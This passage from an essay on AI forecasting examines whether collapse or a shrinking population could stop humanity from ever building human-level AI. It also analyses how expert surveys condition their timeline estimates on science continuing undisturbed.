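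Rodriguez's calculation ends when people industrialise again, but human-level AI also needs advanced chips, which come from factories that depend on specialised suppliers on several continents. A society with steam engines or a few hydroelectric dams would still be a long way from making them. People first went from early steam-powered factories to the microprocessor in about two centuries. If a later society took ten times as long, the step from factories to microprocessors would add only 2,000 years.

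Survivors might also decide not to rebuild, especially if technology had caused the disaster. Rodriguez doubts that this decision would last. Like a ban on AI, it would have to hold everywhere and permanently, and enforcing it worldwide would require advanced technology.

### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Research could fade away without any disaster if there were fewer and fewer people to do it. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, studies what would happen if birth rates stayed below the level needed to replace the population. In a simple version of his model, the stock of knowledge *A* grows at a yearly rate of

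g = αN / A^β,

where *N* is the population, α is a constant and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. There is good evidence that they do become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

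If the population shrinks at a rate η forever, knowledge approaches a limit of

A₀ × (1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β),

where *A₀* and *g₀* are today's stock of knowledge and its growth rate. Suppose knowledge now grows at 1 per cent a year, the population shrinks at 1 per cent a year and β is 3. The limit is then the cube root of 4, so knowledge stops growing about 59 per cent above today's level while the population dwindles towards zero. If human-level AI required 10 per cent more knowledge than people have now, they would get there in about 12 years. If it required twice as much, they never would.

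The model of collapse gives a similar result if *p* is proportional to the number of people. If *p* starts at 1 per cent and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the total chance of success is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. But the world's population hasn't started to shrink, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If *p* stayed at 1 per cent for sixty years before the decline began, the total chance would rise to about 80 per cent.

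Birth rates would also have to stay low forever, which is doubtful. In a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom notes that groups with large families tend to become a bigger share of the population. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose women had nine children on average, although their families have since become much smaller. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that grew by 2 per cent a year while everyone else declined by 1 per cent, the group would be half of the population in about 230 years. But a group that kept its large families and rejected advanced technology would contribute little to building AI.

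Jones himself mentions the spread of such groups as a possible way out, along with AI that can produce ideas. AI could help even if it weren't human-level. If it could do half of researchers' work, a population could shrink considerably before research slowed. This kind of stagnation is therefore most dangerous if AI stops improving soon, long before it can make up for the missing people.

Stagnation in one country would not be enough to stop humanity's progress either. Bostrom points out that when a country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept growing and eventually gained the power to invade it or force it to reform. A single world government would have no such competitors, so its mistakes could last much longer.

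### What expert surveys assume

Surveys of AI researchers are often cited as evidence that human-level AI is coming, but many of them ask respondents to assume step 5. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey in which 170 people estimated, in 2012 and 2013, when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The instructions told them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A 2011 survey began with the words "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress".

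The same condition appears in the largest survey of this kind, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in 2025 using answers from October 2023. They asked one group, with this condition, when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a separate group, without the condition, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

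| Question | Assumes science continues? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Every aspect of human intelligence (2006 conference) | Not stated | 41% answered "never" |
| Most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | Yes | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Every task (Grace and colleagues) | Yes | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Every occupation (Grace and colleagues) | No | 50% chance by 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the last two results is far too large for fear of disaster to explain alone, unless researchers think a collapse is very likely this century. Grace and colleagues mention the missing condition as a possible cause, but the questions also differed in other ways. Respondents who got the occupations question first had to think about particular jobs, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

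Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to name the years by which human-level AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, and let them answer "never". The share who chose "never" was 1.2 per cent for a 10 per cent chance, 4.1 per cent for a 50 per cent chance and 16.5 per cent for a 90 per cent chance. The last group thought the chance would never reach 90 per cent, even if science continued undisturbed, which is a weaker claim than that human-level AI will never exist.

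At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41 per cent of respondents answered "never" to a question about simulating learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". That is a higher standard than doing most jobs. On the same day, only 21 per cent said that people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, so small changes in the question greatly affected the answers.

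The main forecast by Grace and colleagues can't show how many researchers expect human-level AI never to arrive, because they fitted each person's answers with a type of smooth curve that always approaches 100 per cent. This is a reasonable way to estimate a date, but it assumes that human-level AI will eventually be built.

The condition about science does make these surveys useful for estimating *p*, the chance of success while research continues. A 50 per cent chance within 24 years, as in the 2023 survey, equals a constant chance of about 2.8 per cent a year. With the earlier figures for collapse and recovery, the chance that a collapse comes first is then about 7 per cent, and the chance of eventual success is over 99 per cent. These results are only as good as the researchers' forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may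 attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that none of these researchers has a track record of predicting AGI. Experts also disagree widely about nearer events. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. The following year, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

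The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent large forecast, from a survey in April and May. Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, most members of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least nine tenths of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting other events) both answered 80 per cent.

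The institute's summary includes no condition that science continues, so the remaining 20 per cent presumably includes the chance of a disaster. It also includes the chances that AGI arrives in 2101, that it costs six times as much as a person, or that a panel can't agree on whether it has arrived. The chance that humanity never builds AGI can only be part of that 20 per cent.
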